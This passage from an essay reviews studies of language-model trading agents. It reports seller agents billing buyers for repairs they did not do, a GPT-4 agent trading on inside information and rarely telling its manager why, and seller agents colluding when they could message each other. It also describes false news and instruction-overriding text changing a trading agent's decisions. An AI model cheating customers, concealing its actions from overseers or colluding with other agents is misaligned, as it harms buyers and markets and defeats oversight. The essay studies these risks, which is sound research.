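The experiment shows that false information can move this market, but the researchers, not the traders, wrote it. The traders had no particular reason to doubt it, and selling shares is a sensible response to a report that a company is about to fail. The prompts required traders to post but never asked them to move a price, and the paper doesn't test whether any of them tried. Each trader writes its post and its updated belief in the same reply, so researchers could check whether traders praise what they own more than their stated beliefs justify.

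In a larger run with 1,000 traders, the simulated index correlated with the real one at 0.77. This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems because the traders read the real news and GPT-4o's training data covers most of those five months.

### Sellers who know more than their buyers

Cheating for gain is easier to see in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). The market works like a car repair shop. A buyer has either a big or a small problem, both equally likely, and only the seller can tell which. A full repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap repair costs 2 and fixes only the small one. The buyer gains 10 if the repair works and can earn 1.6 by staying away. Sellers can do the cheap repair on a big problem, and can also charge for a full repair they didn't do. The agents exchange no written messages, so a seller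 can lie only by billing for the wrong repair.

Four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, played either one round or sixteen. In the one-round version, sellers with no stated goal always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the full one. Their average price for a full repair was 8. A buyer who expected to be cheated this way would expect to lose 3 on average, and the buyers stayed out of the market. Over sixteen rounds, the sellers lowered their prices and most buyers entered the market, but the sellers kept cheating.

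| What the prompt told sellers to care about | Big problems given the cheap repair, sellers anonymous | Big problems given the cheap repair, sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| Their own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| Fairness between seller and buyer | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| The total earnings of both | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Human sellers in an earlier experiment | 73% | 64% |

A full repair always works, so a buyer whose problem remains can work out that the seller cheated. In the theory of credibility, a speaker with a bad record loses trust, but these buyers mostly chose by price, even when they could recognise the sellers. Among sellers who cared only about their own earnings, the price of a full repair fell to between 4 and 6, so an honest seller would at best have broken even on a big problem. Sellers who cared about total earnings stayed mostly honest and lost money.

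Erlei and Meub also report that making self-interested sellers recognisable lowered buyers' average earnings from 2.50 to 0.87 per round. Luck may explain most of the drop, because the published prices and cheating rates imply that about 69% of problems were small in the anonymous markets but only 48% in the others. If half the problems had been small in both, buyers would have earned about 1.24 in the anonymous markets and 1.05 in the others.

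The prompt for the sellers in the table's first row contained no instruction to cheat or even to maximise their earnings. It did contain an instruction to find a strategy and a reminder that they had no legal duty to solve the buyer's problem, so the model may have treated the task as a game it could win by cheating. Adding one sentence about fairness ended nearly all of the cheating on big problems. The behaviour is therefore easy to change, but a company that profits from it has little reason to add that sentence.

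### When the models can write to each other

*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers two experiments in which models could communicate as well as trade. In one, GPT-4 learned inside information while managing investments under pressure. It usually traded on the information illegally and rarely told its manager why. In the other, language-model sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

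*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test with assigned roles, in which checks on trades alone did not affect the messages.

### Traders that ignore the crowd

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow other traders. They repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four models from 2024 and early 2025.

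The traders trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and earlier trades but no messages. *Herding* means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority. In the first version, the price responds fully to each trade, so herding is never profitable. In the second, the program that sets the price has no information about whether there is any news, and it adjusts the price only slightly. Earlier trades then contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, so herding can be profitable.

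The models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions in the first version, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded in either version. When they ignored their signal and traded, they went against the crowd.

The models' explanations show that they often overlooked useful evidence, although Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational". One model received a bad signal after a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and it still bought. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance of the high value, which makes the asset worth 30. But the price already reflected the earlier sales, and combining it with the bad signal gives a value of only about 7.

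In the second version, herding would have been optimal in more than a third of decisions. When the researchers told the models each time herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the laboratory's currency. Herding was optimal in about 82% of decisions in those runs, so the models still often failed to herd when they should have. Their reluctance to herd therefore depended partly on the instructions and partly on the models themselves, and a firm that tunes its traders for profit could reduce it.

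Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misread its own signals when red meant good news and green meant bad news, making the wrong trade every time even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected.

### Traders that believe the news

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a trading agent false news about 15 US shares. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt contained market data, news and an instruction to follow trends. False news changed 62% of its decisions. Without false news, none of 150 repeated decisions changed, so random variation doesn't explain the result. Text written to override the agent's instructions changed only 14% of decisions.

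In a separate set of tests, where the false items imitated real kinds of market event, 87% of the changed decisions went in the intended direction. The same false claim could succeed every time or never, depending on how it was presented. False news still succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated the decision, but only 9% of the time when several agents reported to one that made the final decision.

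Wang and Saxena warn that a single false post could push many agents into the same trade at once. Their main tests ran one agent at a time, so they infer this because such agents read the same feeds and follow similar instructions. The inference is reasonable, but how far the price would move also depends on how much money the agents control and who trades against them.

This is consistent with the Federal Reserve result. The prompt in the herding experiment presents the private signal as evidence and states how reliable it is, but the trader must work out what other people's trades mean. In the false-news experiment, the lie appears where the agent would normally find evidence. In both cases, the models act on what the prompt presents as information, so they can all make the same trade without reacting to one another.

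Suppose eight traders each receive a separate signal that is wrong 30% of the time, and each follows their own. They will all be wrong about once in 15,000 cases. If they all receive the same signal, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee mention the second case, which economists call *spurious herding*, but their experiment doesn't test it because each trader receives a separate signal.

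A model could treat a forum post as evidence or as somebody else's opinion. Ren and colleagues cite the study *Fin-Bias*, in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. That suggests a post written as analysis may influence a model more than seeing other traders buy. Traders in TwinMarket read both news and posts, so the rumour experiment can't separate the effects of news from those of posts.

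The false-news study also doesn't show that models are more gullible than people, because its main tests have no human comparison. Real markets have reacted to false news too. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and US shares lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes. The trading agent was following its prompt when it acted on the news. A fairer test of its judgement would show it which sources had been wrong before and measure whether it stopped believing them.

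### Trading with real money

Language models already trade outside simulations. Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts. In Alpha Arena, a public contest, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money over a short season.

A November 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues found no study that had measured coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, so it gives little evidence about whether such coordination happens. Most of the evidence on collusion and herding comes from simulations. A standard measure of herding in economics tests whether more traders are on the same side of an asset than chance would explain. Researchers could apply it to some live contests whose trades are recorded on public blockchains, but none of the reviewed studies had done so.

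A high score would still be hard to interpret, since agents may trade alike because they read the same news, have similar prompts or exchange messages. High prices among language-model traders may also reflect poor trading instead of collusion. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), models traded only by placing orders in a classic laboratory market where people soon settle near the competitive price. By the last round, even the best-performing model's prices were about three times as scattered as those in the human experiment.

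To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need to know what each agent read and wrote before it traded. An exchange's records don't contain this, and Ren and colleagues found no study that kept everything needed to reconstruct even one agent's decision.
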